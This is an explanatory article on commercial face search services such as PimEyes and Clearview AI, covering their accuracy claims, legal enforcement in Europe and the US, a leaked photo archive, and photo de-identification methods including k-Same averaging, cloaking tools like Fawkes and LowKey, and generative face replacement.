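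Biometric Update reported in June 2024 that police searches on Clearview had doubled within a year. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract with the company in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview developing spoof detection for AI-generated manipulated faces*.

### What "99.5% accuracy" could mean

PimEyes advertises an accuracy of 99.5% on its home page but gives 98% further down the same page, which would mean four times as many errors. It names no test, threshold or auditor for either figure on that page. The 99.5% could mean at least three things, with very different consequences for a search.

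An accuracy of 99.5% could mean that the software classifies 99.5% of photo pairs correctly in a 1:1 test. If half the pairs show different people and the software makes false matches and misses true matches equally often, this accuracy corresponds to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.5%. At that rate, a search of 10 billion images would produce about 50 million false matches. PimEyes must use a much stricter threshold or show only the highest-scoring results, so the 99.5% figure would be of little use in judging its searches.

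By 99.5%, the company could instead mean its hit rate for people who are in the index. A customer's chance of success would then still depend on the index's coverage. The company could also mean that 99.5% of the results it shows are correct. One photo in 200 would then be wrong, but the figure wouldn't show how many people the search misses.

Testing a search on this scale is difficult. To expect only one false match among 10 billion images, PimEyes would need a false match rate of one in 10 billion. A rule of thumb is to run enough comparisons to expect ten false matches, which at that rate would take 100 billion independent comparisons. At one in 100 million, the strictest rate that Dai and colleagues could measure, each search would produce about 100 false matches. The correct photos might still come first, but a customer who scrolled down would see photos of strangers. PimEyes results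 shown by Michigan Public included a person unconnected with the search.

FaceCheck.ID labels scores of 90 to 100 as a "Certain Match" and 83 to 89 as a "Confident Match". Without the false match rate at a score of 90, a customer cannot tell whether "certain" is justified. The FaceCheck.ID home page warns that many unrelated people look alike and that nobody should rely on a face search alone.

Independent tests of Clearview AI's software have not measured searches of the company's own index. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reported that the software scored above 99% in NIST's 1:1 test in 2021. Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021) objected that the company sells 1:N searches, which compare one photo with many. NIST has since tested the software in 1:N searches, but with a gallery of 1.6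 million photos, and Clearview's index is more than 40,000 times as large.

In a statement of its principles, Clearview AI says its "99%" figure refers to the NIST 1:1 test or to a "Rank 50" result on MegaFace, an academic benchmark. A Rank 50 result counts a search as successful if the right person is anywhere among the top 50 candidates, so software could score 100% even if it ranked 49 strangers above the right person in every search.

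### From a match to a dossier

After finding a name, a searcher usually has to look up other details about the person separately. Clearview AI is testing a tool called InquiryIQ that would automate this step. The prototype takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which summarizes a September 2026 report by the magazine WIRED.

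The company had not released InquiryIQ to police when the report appeared. It calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and says a person would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found each fact. Such a record would be an improvement over notes from a manual search if it included the weak leads and discarded candidates.

Verification may catch errors in the facts about a person better than errors in the match itself. Suppose a tool matches a man's photo to Peter Hale, with an 80% chance of being right, and then finds five facts, each with a 95% chance of being about Hale. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five facts describe the man in the photo is 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 62%. An investigator can use public records to confirm that Hale lives at a certain address, but not that he is the man in the photo.

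Clearview AI has also tried to obtain data that was not on the public web. According to court records described by 404 Media, it tried to buy Social Security numbers, email addresses and mugshots while building its database. The deal led to a dispute with the seller, and an arbitrator awarded Clearview AI money that the seller had not paid.

PimEyes also lets customers take a photo with their device's camera and search with it immediately, so a phone can replace the glasses used in the I-XRAY project.

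### Limits on who may search for whom

PimEyes presents itself mainly as a way for people to find photos of themselves. Users must confirm that they are of legal age and have a legal right to run the search. But the company also markets the service to lawyers and private investigators, and its most expensive plan has no daily limit. Someone checking only their own face would have little use for even 75 searches a day. FaceCheck.ID openly offers searches for other people, inviting customers to "Find People Online by Photo".

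A confirmation box stops only people who answer honestly. PimEyes also looks for suspicious search patterns, and it had blocked more than 150 accounts by June 2025, according to Biometric Update. That is about one account in 3,300, based on the more than 500,000 users the company now reports. Most of the 14,424 enforcement actions it later counted for January to October must have been milder than a block, unless enforcement increased sharply after June. Neither figure measures how many improper searches went unnoticed, and someone who looks up only one person may leave no pattern to detect.

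In October 2023, PimEyes introduced age detection to block searches for children's faces, while FaceCheck.ID says it has trained its software not to index them. Blocking searches stops someone from searching with a picture of a 10-year-old, but an old school photo might still appear when someone searches for the same person as an adult. Keeping children's faces out of the index would prevent matches to childhood photos in both cases. Both methods depend on estimating age from a face, and mistakes are most likely with teenagers close to 18. The companies' home pages give no error rates for these controls.

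Ton-That, then chief executive of Clearview AI, said in a 2022 statement, *Response from Clearview AI to allegations about selling data*, that agencies use the service only to investigate crimes that have already happened. The searches for friends and relatives found a year earlier were inconsistent with such a rule.

### Opt-outs and takedowns

Someone who finds their photo through a face search can try to remove it from the website that published it or from the search results. If the website removes it, services that have not already copied the photo can no longer find it there, whereas removal from one service's results leaves the original online for the others to find.

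PimEyes helps customers send takedown requests to websites. It told Biometric Update in July 2025 that it had handled nearly 582,000 requests so far that year and that 336,000 (58%) had led to deletion. It also gave an average of 390 requests per day, which would total only about 80,000 by mid-July. Perhaps one request often covers several photos, or the larger total covers several years.

If the 58% success rate is correct, roughly 246,000 requests had not succeeded. The successful requests removed 336,000 photos, about 0.01% of the 3.5 billion that PimEyes said it had indexed at the time. That percentage understates the benefit to individuals, because deleting the only named photo of Daniel would protect him completely from this kind of search. But if five websites each had one named photo of him and each request had an independent 58% chance of success, he would have only a 7% chance of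 getting all five removed.

FaceCheck.ID calls its removal form a "DMCA Takedown Request", a reference to American copyright law. Under that law, the photographer usually owns the copyright in a photo. A friend took harborfox's beach photo, so Daniel might not own the copyright even though the photo shows his face. FaceCheck.ID may still accept his request, but copyright was not designed to protect the person in the picture.

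To offer an opt-out that covers future photos, a service has to keep an embedding of Daniel's face, or something equivalent, so it can recognize and hide new pictures of him. He would have to trust the company with the data he wants it to stop using.

### The ClarityCheck exposure

Search services also receive photos from their customers that may never have been public. In August 2026, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding 9,042,977 image files belonging to ClarityCheck, a US-registered service that promises to find the names and social profiles of people in photos. Information Security Buzz reports that the files, which totaled 450 gigabytes, had no password or encryption. Most were in folders called "faces" and "profiles", and they included pictures of children.

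The incident shows a risk common to all services that accept uploads. It is not evidence about the security of a face recognition index, because ClarityCheck denies using face recognition. Fowler thought some of the pictures had come from dating accounts and private profiles. If the stranger had uploaded harborfox's beach photo, it could have been among the exposed files, even though Daniel had never used ClarityCheck and might never have heard of it.

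Fowler found the storage address in the code of a public web page. In The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*, ClarityCheck objects to "publicly exposed" because search engines did not list the address. That made the files harder to find, but anyone with the address could open them. A separate flaw let people enter a name and see possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

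Accounts conflict on how quickly ClarityCheck responded. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* says the company acted quickly after Fowler contacted it. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, reports that ClarityCheck had received earlier warnings and closed access only after WIRED contacted it in July.

Fowler found no evidence that anyone had misused the images, but he could not tell whether other people had downloaded them. Some files had dates older than ClarityCheck's stated 14-day limit for keeping uploads. PimEyes promises never to store uploaded images without permission. The ClarityCheck case is a reason to have outsiders check such promises, but it is not evidence that PimEyes breaks its own.

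### The argument from public availability

Clearview AI argues that it searches only information that is already public. Its strongest examples involve victims and missing people. The company and the National Child Protection Task Force announced in its *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) that they had located 34 missing children and teenagers. Operations like this also use ordinary police methods, so the number does not show how many children a face search found, though even one such match could matter greatly to a family.

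The Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview AI for law enforcement investigations when it sought six accounts for missing-person cases, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). In his US Senate testimony, *Hoan Ton-That Statement*, Ton-That argued that regulation should allow searches of public information after a crime, with strong safeguards, because such searches could reduce child exploitation.

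In a 2021 decision quoted by Vlačihová, the French data protection authority, CNIL, held that publishing a photo does not make this use acceptable, because people who post photos do not reasonably expect a company to build a police face recognition system from them. European data protection law also distinguishes a photo from the biometric data that software extracts from it. People can view Daniel's portrait without an embedding, but a search service needs one to find it among billions of others.

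The regulators have the stronger argument, because an index makes publicly available photos far easier to search. A person looking at one image per second would need 317 years to view 10 billion, while PimEyes can search that many in under five seconds. The evidence about missing children is still a good reason to let trained investigators search under supervision. It gives much less support to selling searches to anyone, although public services have also helped find fugitives.

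### European law and its enforcement

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. PimEyes advertises more than 50 million index updates a day. If these updates add faces from across the web, the law appears to prohibit this expansion, even though the company began building its index before the ban.

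PimEyes still operates. Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that the responsible regulator, Germany's Federal Network Agency, has said little about enforcing the ban, and that the German government is looking for ways around it.

PimEyes's director, Giorgi Gobronidze, denies that the company processes biometric data, which has special protection under European law. He told Biometric Update that PimEyes compares general features of photos, such as shapes, colors and contrast. He argued that handling biometric data for billions of people would take as much energy as a small city uses.

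His explanation is hard to accept. The company advertises "advanced face recognition technology" on its home page. Storing 3.5 billion embeddings would take only about 7 terabytes, and one graphics processor could compute them in about 40 days if it handled 1,000 faces per second. PimEyes also matched the mugshot of a man who had been on the run for more than 27 years to a photo of his retirement party in Thailand, and two such pictures would have little in common except the face.

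Clearview AI has faced more enforcement. Vlačihová puts its European fines at 107 million euros, including 20 million each from Italy and Greece. The Greek authority also ordered the company to delete data and stop processing it, but could not serve the order. The law requires foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview AI has not done so, which makes it harder for regulators to pursue the case, and the fines have therefore had little practical effect.

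The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, and the case is still in progress. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company denies monitoring anyone's behavior. British data protection law can apply to a foreign company if it monitors the behavior of people in the UK, so Clearview AI is disputing the regulator's authority as well as the fine. The regulator also opened a case on PimEyes in 2022 but later dropped it, and proceedings in the German state of Baden-Württemberg were on hold in mid-2025.

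### Biometric law in the United States

Illinois has one of the strongest American laws on biometric data. It requires private companies to obtain written consent before collecting face scans. It also lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator, which avoids some of the difficulty in Europe.

Biometric Update reports that an Illinois court refused to dismiss one suit against Clearview AI, rejecting the company's argument that the First Amendment protects the biometric processing of public data. The court did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law. In 2024, Clearview agreed to settle a class action, though activist groups in California urged people covered by the settlement to reject it. Five Illinois residents sued PimEyes in 2023 under the same law as in the Illinois case against Clearview.

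Legal protection depends on where a person lives and whether a court has jurisdiction over the company. An index built from web photos does not reliably record where people live, so a service would have to work that out before it could remove everyone in Illinois or Britain. This may be one reason Clearview AI says the deletion order in the British case could end its business.

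## How photo de-identification works

Opt-outs and lawsuits deal with photos that a search service has already collected. A person or a website can also de-identify a photo before anyone collects it, which means altering it so that nobody can recognize the person while keeping it useful for some purpose. If Daniel covered his face in the beach photo with a black box, the stranger's software would have no face to match, but other members of the dating site couldn't see what he looks like.

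### Weighing privacy against utility

In a survey of 112 methods, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, describe the task as finding the alteration with the highest value of

λₚ*P* + λᵤ*U* + λ_q*Q* + δλᵣ*S*

*P* measures how well the altered photo hides identity, *U* how well it serves its purpose, and *Q* how natural it looks. *S* measures how well someone with the right key, and nobody else, can restore the original. Each λ is a weight, and δ is 1 if anyone needs to restore the photo and 0 if not.

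The best method depends on how much weight is given to privacy, utility and appearance. Suppose a black box scores 1 for privacy, 0 for utility and 0.2 for appearance, while a computer-generated replacement face scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, the generated face has the higher total, 2.4 to 1.2. If privacy counts ten times as much as each of the others, the black box has the higher total, 10.2 to 9.6. A witness in hiding might weight privacy that heavily, while a researcher who studies smiles might choose equal weights.

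Wei and colleagues require that neither software nor a human viewer can recognize the person in the altered photo. The photo should also not match anyone else, so a new face that hid Daniel perfectly but matched Peter Hale would fail.

Papers on de-identification measure utility by whether programs can still perform tasks on the altered photo, such as detecting a smile that was in the original. A stranger's smiling face could pass that test, but Daniel's dating photo has to show what he looks like, which is nearly the opposite of hiding him. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) compared 12 methods and found no type that was best at both privacy and utility.

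### Masking, pixelation and blurring

Masking replaces part of the picture with a solid color. A bar over the eyes leaves the nose, mouth and jaw visible, while a box over the whole face leaves only the surroundings. If an unmasked copy of the beach photo is online, an ordinary reverse image search might still find it from the background.

Pixelation divides the face into squares and gives every pixel in a square the average value of that square. The numbers below are invented brightness values, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), for 16 pixels at the corner of an eye. The left half is skin, and the right half includes part of the dark eye. Each square is two pixels wide.

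| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200, 190, 180, 170 | 200, 200, 110, 110 |
| Row 2 | 210, 200, 60, 30 | 200, 200, 110, 110 |
| Row 3 | 205, 195, 50, 20 | 200, 200, 100, 100 |
| Row 4 | 200, 200, 170, 160 | 200, 200, 100, 100 |

For example, the value 110 is (180 + 170 + 60 + 30) / 4. Pixelation has removed the sharp edge between the eyelid and the eye, along with the small variations in the skin. The average brightness of the patch is still 152.5, and the right side is still much darker than the left.

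Nobody can calculate the original 16 values from the four averages, because many different patches have the same averages. The stranger could still find a match without them by pixelating every portrait in the gallery in the same way and looking for similar averages. *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (Newton, Sweeney and Malin, 2003) calls this attack parrot recognition.

A pixelated face may keep enough information for that to work. An aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 values. Averaging the pixels in squares 16 pixels wide reduces these to 49 values, which can each range from 0 to 255 and so still allow about 10¹¹⁸ combinations. Most of those would not look like faces, and two photos of Daniel would not give identical averages, but the combinations leave ample room for differences between people. *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues,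 2006) describes a pixelated photo as essentially a low-resolution version of the original.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, in *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, give the usual weights for a neighbor *x* pixels across and *y* pixels down:

*G*(*x*, *y*) = (1 / 2πσ²) *e*^(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2σ²)

Nearby pixels count most in the average, and a larger σ spreads it over a wider area. In a simpler blur along one row, each pixel's new value might be half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. The middle pixels of row 2 would then change from 200 and 60 to 167.5 and 87.5. The difference between them shrinks from 140 to 80, so the edge is softer but still there.

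Anyone with the file can use these methods. Daniel could apply them on his phone, or the dating site could apply them to every upload. But nobody can calculate in advance how much blur or how large a square would keep recognition below a given rate. A solid mask over the whole face guarantees that the covered area can't be used to tell people apart, because that area is identical in all masked photos.

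### Replacing faces with a group average

Newton and colleagues developed a method with a guarantee that leaves a face in the picture. They wanted organizations to be able to share surveillance video without letting the recipients identify everyone in it. Their algorithm, k-Same, first appeared in the 2003 technical report and then in a journal article with the same title in 2005. It takes a collection of aligned faces and a number *k* chosen by the owner, then works as follows:

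1. Pick any remaining face and find the *k* faces most similar to it, counting the face itself.
2. Average these *k* faces pixel by pixel.
3. Replace each of the *k* faces with a copy of the average, and remove the originals from the collection.
4. Repeat until fewer than 2*k* faces remain, and treat those as the last group.

Suppose *k* = 5 and the pixel at the corner of the mouth has the values 90, 110, 100, 130 and 70 in five similar faces. Their average, 100, replaces the original value in all five photos. Averaging every other pixel the same way makes the five altered photos identical.

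With *k* = 5 and 23 faces, the condition in step 4 makes the algorithm form three groups of five and a last group of eight. The version printed by Gross, Airoldi and colleagues lacks this condition, so its last group can contain fewer than *k* faces. In this example, the last group would have three faces, and the people in it would have less protection than promised.

Averaging similar faces keeps more detail than masking them. Newton and colleagues measured how far an altered photo was from the original by adding up the squared differences between pixels and taking the square root. In an example with two faces, black masks gave distances of 14,187 and 14,869, while averaging gave 2,143 and 2,153. Both methods left a one in two chance of telling which person was which.

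Finding the best groups would take too long for a large collection, so the algorithm uses reasonable ones. A poor grouping makes the faces less realistic but does not weaken the guarantee.

### Why recognition cannot exceed 1/k

Suppose a recognition program receives one of the *k* identical photos and answers with the name of person *i* with probability *qᵢ*. The copies do not differ, so the program has the same probabilities for each of them. It is right about person *i*'s copy with probability *qᵢ*, and its average success over the group is

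(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ) / *k* ≤ 1/*k*

The inequality holds because the probabilities of different answers cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose Daniel is in a group of five with Peter Hale and three other men. A program that always answers "Daniel" is right about his copy and wrong about the other four, so it is right 20% of the time, and the stranger can't tell which copy is Daniel's. A program that picks one of the five men at random is also right 20% of the time, and one that sometimes names a man outside the group does worse.

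The argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it also covers human viewers and any software invented since 2003. No other commonly used family of methods has such a general guarantee. However, the guarantee depends on several conditions that real photo collections often don't meet.

The collection must contain only one photo of each person. If it has three photos of Daniel, they probably resemble one another and end up in the same group of five. Guessing "Daniel" is then right for three of the five copies, or 60%. If all five photos show him, the average is a picture of Daniel. Gross and Sweeney confirmed in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification* that recognition rates could far exceed 1/*k* when a collection included several expressions of each person.

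The owner must also have the whole collection at the start, because the original algorithm has no step for adding a new face. Gross and Sweeney contrast an office building, where the cameras record a known set of employees, with a street corner, where nobody knows who will walk past.

De-identifying the photo hides Daniel's identity only if the stranger has no other clues. Harborfox's profile gives his age as 41, so if the other four men in his group are in their twenties, the stranger can tell that he is Daniel. Even without knowing which of the five men he is, the stranger can learn any fact that all five share, as with the hospital patients who all had cancer.

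Separate releases can also undo the protection. Suppose two organizations publish averaged photos of harborfox, and Daniel is the only man who is in both groups. Someone who knows the members of each group can identify harborfox as Daniel, even though each release is safe by itself.

The method is also of little use for dating profiles. Daniel cannot use it alone because he does not have the other members' photos. The site could use it, but each member's photo would then show the same face as at least four others.

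### Avoiding ghosting and keeping expressions

Averaging the pixels of different faces often produces "ghosting", or faint double outlines. The software lines up the eyes and the tip of the nose, but the mouths and jaws still fall in different places. If one man's mouth is 60 pixels below his eyes and another's is 70 pixels below, the average has two faint mouths.

In their 2006 paper, Gross and colleagues avoided this by averaging descriptions of faces instead of pixels. They used an active appearance model, which represents the shape of a face as

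*s* = *s*₀ + *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *pₘsₘ*

Here *s*₀ is the average positions of a set of points on the face. Each *sᵢ* is a common way in which faces differ from that average, and *pᵢ* measures how strongly a particular face differs in that way. A similar formula describes brightness and color once the software has stretched every face to the same shape.

The new algorithm, k-Same-M, calculates these numbers for each photo, averages them over the *k* most similar faces and draws one face from the result. The two mouths at 60 and 70 pixels become one mouth at 65. Everyone in the group receives the same face, so the 1/*k* limit still applies. k-Same-M takes more preparation because people must mark the points by hand on the photos used to build the model. The team marked all 498 photos for its experiments.

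Plain k-Same can also change a person's expression. In one example from Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, a man with a neutral expression appears to smile at *k* = 5, presumably because some of the faces averaged with his were smiling. Their remedy, k-Same-Select, groups the photos by expression, gender or another label and runs k-Same separately on each group. When the photos are grouped by expression, smiling faces are averaged only with other smiling faces.

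Every extra label makes the sets smaller. Sorting 40 people by gender and two expressions gives four sets averaging 10 people, enough for two groups of five in each. If the owner also wanted to keep five age bands, there would be 20 sets averaging two people, too few for *k* = 5. The owner would have to give up a label, lower *k* or find more people.

*k-Same-Net* (2019) replaces averaging with a neural network that generates an artificial face for each group. The owner can choose the face's expression, age or gender. According to Wei and colleagues, the network learns from photos of a separate set of people, and the 1/*k* limit still holds.

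### Cloaking a photo with small pixel changes

Cloaking changes the embedding that face-matching software computes from a photo while leaving the face looking much the same to people. It is the only type of de-identification designed to preserve a person's likeness, so it suits dating profiles best, but a colleague could still recognize the person.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) writes the goal as finding the pixel changes Δ*x* that

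maximize *D*(*f*(*x* + Δ*x*), *f*(*x*)), subject to ‖Δ*x*‖ ≤ ε

The recognition model *f* turns a photo into an embedding, *D* is the distance between two embeddings, and ε limits how much the photo can change so that it still looks normal.

Small changes to a photo can have a large effect on a match score because there are so many pixels. Suppose changing any pixel of an aligned face by one brightness level, out of 256, raises or lowers the score by 0.00002. Random changes of two levels to all 12,544 pixels would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.005. If every change lowered the score, it would fall by 0.5. Cloaking software calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score, makes a small change, and repeats the calculation because these directions shift as the picture changes.

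In the example with three-number embeddings, Daniel's beach photo (0.6, 0.8, 0) and office portrait (0.8, 0.6, 0) had a score of 0.96. If a cloak moves the portrait's embedding to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), the score drops to 0.58, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the search no longer links the two photos.

#### Misleading software that learns each person

The cloaking program in *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) was designed against a company that collects labeled photos of many people and trains software to tell them apart. It is meant to make the software learn the wrong appearance for the user.

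Fawkes randomly picks several people from a public photo collection and chooses as its target the one whose embeddings are farthest from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photos with a photo of the target and adjusts the user's photo until the two embeddings are close, within a limit on visible change. Using a real person as the target avoids extreme embeddings that the company might notice and discard.

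The company's software now associates Daniel's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When someone submits a new, uncloaked photo of him, the software finds the closest match in its database. If Daniel's cloaked photos are at (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) and Peter Hale's photos are at (0, 0.8, 0.6), the beach photo scores 0.58 for Daniel and 0.64 for Hale, so the software names Hale.

Shan and colleagues count this as successful protection because the software has failed to recognize the user. For Hale it is a false match.

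#### Evading a search with a fixed model

Most face search services do not train their software on each person they index. *Protego* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one already trained model processes both the indexed photos and the customer's photo. Because the model's training is finished, a cloak can only change the embedding of the cloaked photo, not what the model has learned.

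That is also harder in one respect. Software that must choose among known people makes a mistake as soon as someone else matches slightly better, as Hale did. A search service may show its customer 50 candidates, so cloaking has to make dozens of strangers match better than Daniel before he drops off the list.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, built their program for this situation and argue that Fawkes rests on an outdated idea of how recognition works. LowKey looks for an altered photo *x*′ that maximizes

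(1 / 2*n*) Σᵢ [ ‖*fᵢ*(*A*(*x*)) − *fᵢ*(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*fᵢ*(*A*(*x*)) − *fᵢ*(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖² ] − α LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

The first distance measures how far the altered photo's embedding is from the original's. The second repeats the comparison after a slight blur, *G*, so that a search service cannot remove the cloak by smoothing the photo. *A* is the step that detects and aligns the face. LPIPS estimates how different the two photos look to people, and α sets the weight of that estimate.

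The sum covers *n* recognition models, four in LowKey's case, because the user does not know which model a service uses. A cloak that works against several models is more likely to work against an unknown one. For the same reason, Fawkes computes its cloaks with a model trained to resist small changes, since a cloak that works against that model tends to work against others.

#### What the user has to do

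LowKey protects photos that end up in the gallery, so Daniel would cloak his office portrait before posting it. If a search service already has the original portrait, he could cloak the beach photo instead, since the score depends equally on both photos.

Cloaking both photos could make them easier to match if Fawkes moves them toward the same target, because they would also move closer to each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the portrait moves to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) and the beach photo to (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Their score is then 0.99, up from 0.96 without cloaks. Fawkes was built for comparisons between cloaked photos and new, uncloaked ones.

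A cloak also protects only the photo it is applied to. Shan and colleagues tell users to cloak most of their photos, remove name tags from group pictures and try to keep uncloaked photos offline. Daniel doesn't control his employer's website or his friends' albums, and one clear photo posted with his name may be enough for a match.

Computing a separate cloak for each photo takes time, so some newer programs compute one pattern per person and add it to all of that person's photos. Protego does this, and *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs only one photo of the user to create the pattern.

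No cloak mathematically guarantees a limit on recognition. A service can change its model at any time, but a cloaked photo stays the same after the user posts it. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* argues that small pixel changes cannot protect people reliably and proposes generating a new version of the face instead.

### Replacing a face with a generated one

A generative model can create a realistic face that belongs to nobody. The earlier methods mostly use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. One generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photos, so the first learns to generate convincing ones.

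DeepPrivacy is a well-known GAN method. According to *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (2023), it finds the face, records the positions of a few points such as the eyes and nose, and blanks out the rectangle around the face. The GAN then fills the gap with a new face that fits the recorded points and the background.

*IdentityDP* (2021) notes that the main advantage of this design is that the GAN never receives the original face and so cannot copy it. This also means the GAN has no information about whether the person was smiling or how old they were. The new face keeps the pose but may differ in everything else.

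Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, extend DeepPrivacy to keep more of the original. Their version gives the GAN 68 points instead of seven, enough to trace the eyebrows, lips and jaw, so that the new face can have the same expression. The software then corrects the lighting. It treats each pixel as the product of how much light the skin reflects and how much light falls on it:

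new pixel = reflectance of the generated face × light in the original photo

If the generated cheek reflects 60% of the light and Daniel's cheek was in shadow, with a light level of 0.5, the new pixel has a value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The last step preserves skin tone by giving the colors the same average and spread as in the original.

Each of these steps restores some information from the original photo. Celona and colleagues designed the steps to leave out identity, but 68 points also describe the shape of a face to some extent, and skin tone can help a stranger rule out candidates. That risk may be acceptable for a researcher who needs accurate expressions but is probably too high for someone in hiding.

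Another approach, from the 2023 paper, is to search among the faces a GAN can generate. The GAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The software adjusts the code until a recognition model rates the new face as different enough from the original and another model rates its attributes as still similar. The background is also new, which Wei and colleagues count as an advantage because the original surroundings could identify the person.

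IdentityDP separates a face's identity features from its other attributes, then alters the identity features. It relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. This gives it a formal basis that most generative methods lack, but it is designed to produce faces that look similar to the originals.

#### Diffusion models

Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove increasing amounts of random noise from photos. A trained model can start from pure noise and produce a realistic picture in many small steps. To replace a face, the software usually runs this process only on the face region and keeps the rest of the photo.

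*Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (Salar, Liu and Zhao, 2025) describes software that lets the user choose which parts of a face stay unchanged. At each generation step, the software also nudges the new face toward attributes chosen in advance. It uses an existing diffusion model without further training.

*Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025) trains a model to separate identity from the other features of a photo. The model learns from pairs of photos that show the same person but differ in other respects. To de-identify a photo, it keeps the other features and replaces the identity with one drawn at random from those it has learned to generate.

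Identity and attributes are never perfectly separated, since the shape of a jaw or the way someone smiles is both an attribute and a clue to identity. According to *HYDRO* (2026), the dominant methods can leave subtle traces that an attacker could use to reconstruct the original face. HYDRO tries to make reconstruction impossible with a diffusion model that steers the new face away from the original's embedding.

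Daniel could run some of these programs himself, or the dating site could run them on every upload. Either way, the programs would protect him from the stranger's search if they worked as intended. But the altered photo would lead a man meeting harborfox for a drink to expect someone who looked different.

### Faces that a key can restore

Sometimes an authorized person needs to recover the original face, for example when police have to identify someone in a shop's de-identified security footage. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* describes a method for this that uses a 128-bit secret key, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys.

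The software runs a diffusion model in reverse, turning the original photo into noise in 50 steps. The steps involve no chance, so the same photo always gives the same noise. The key then determines which of the noise values in the face region change sign. Four of the values might change as follows:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Noise from the original face | 0.4, −1.1, 0.7, −0.2 |
| Signs from the key | +, −, −, + |
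| Noise for the new face | 0.4, 1.1, −0.7, −0.2 |

This type of random noise is symmetrical around zero, so the changed values are as plausible as the original ones. When the model turns them back into a picture, the face is realistic but different. Hair and background stay the same because the software puts them back at every step.

To restore the original, someone with the key converts the new photo into noise and flips the same signs again, which returns them to their original values. A wrong key flips different values and produces a different realistic face, so an attacker cannot tell from the picture alone whether a guess was right. In practice, the restored faces resembled the originals but were not exact copies.

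A reversible method moves part of the risk from the photo to the key. If one key protects a whole archive, anyone who steals that key can restore every face. The owner therefore has to decide who holds the key and under what conditions they may use it.

*FaceAnonyMixer* (Alam, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses a key to choose a replacement face, and even someone who has the key cannot recover the original face from it. Different photos of Daniel would all show the same artificial man, so a website could recognize him as a returning user without storing his real face. If the artificial face became linked to his name, he could change the key to get a new face that does not match the old one.

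*SIDeR* (2026) makes a face look different to people but keeps it recognizable to software, and a key restores the original. This could help a company check identities without showing employees the customers' faces. It would not protect harborfox from face search, because the stranger's software should still be able to match the altered photo to Daniel.

### The four families compared

Some methods work before or during capture, using patterned glasses, makeup, projected light, or a camera that records too little detail to recognize anyone. The table covers methods that alter an existing photo.

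| Family | Formal guarantee | Visible change | Attributes kept | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, pixelation and blurring | None, except for a solid mask over the whole face | Obvious | Surroundings and, with weaker settings, rough shape and coloring | Anyone who has the photo, before posting it |
| k-Same | Recognition of at most 1/*k*, if the conditions hold | The face becomes an average of at least *k* people | Features the group shares; expression or gender in selective versions | Whoever holds the whole collection |
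| Cloaking | None | Slight | Nearly everything, including the person's likeness | The person pictured, and anyone else who posts photos of them |
| Generated faces | Usually none; a few methods add *k*-anonymity or differential privacy | A realistic face of somebody else | Pose and usually background; expression, age or lighting in some versions | The person or website posting the photo, and a key holder if the change is reversible |

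## Tests of de-identified photos

A test of a de-identification method measures how often software can still match the altered photos to the right person. The result depends on how well the tester prepares the software. In 2005, Newton and colleagues distinguished naive recognition, in which the software compares altered photos with ordinary ones, from parrot recognition, in which it compares them with photos altered in the same way. Parrot recognition usually makes matching easier. Later researchers also trained the software on altered photos so that it could learn which facial features survive the alteration.

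A de-identification method that works against ordinary face-matching software can fail against software trained on altered photos. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the cloaking program Protego on 192 people with a gallery of 107,676 photos. Ordinary software ranked the right person first for 5 of them. After training on altered photos of other people, the software ranked the right person first for 169. A developer who ran only the first search could have reported that Protego protects 97% of its users.

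Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) argue in *Fantômas* that most published tests assume an attacker who does not know the photo has been altered. They consider this unrealistic because a blurred face, for example, is easy to spot.

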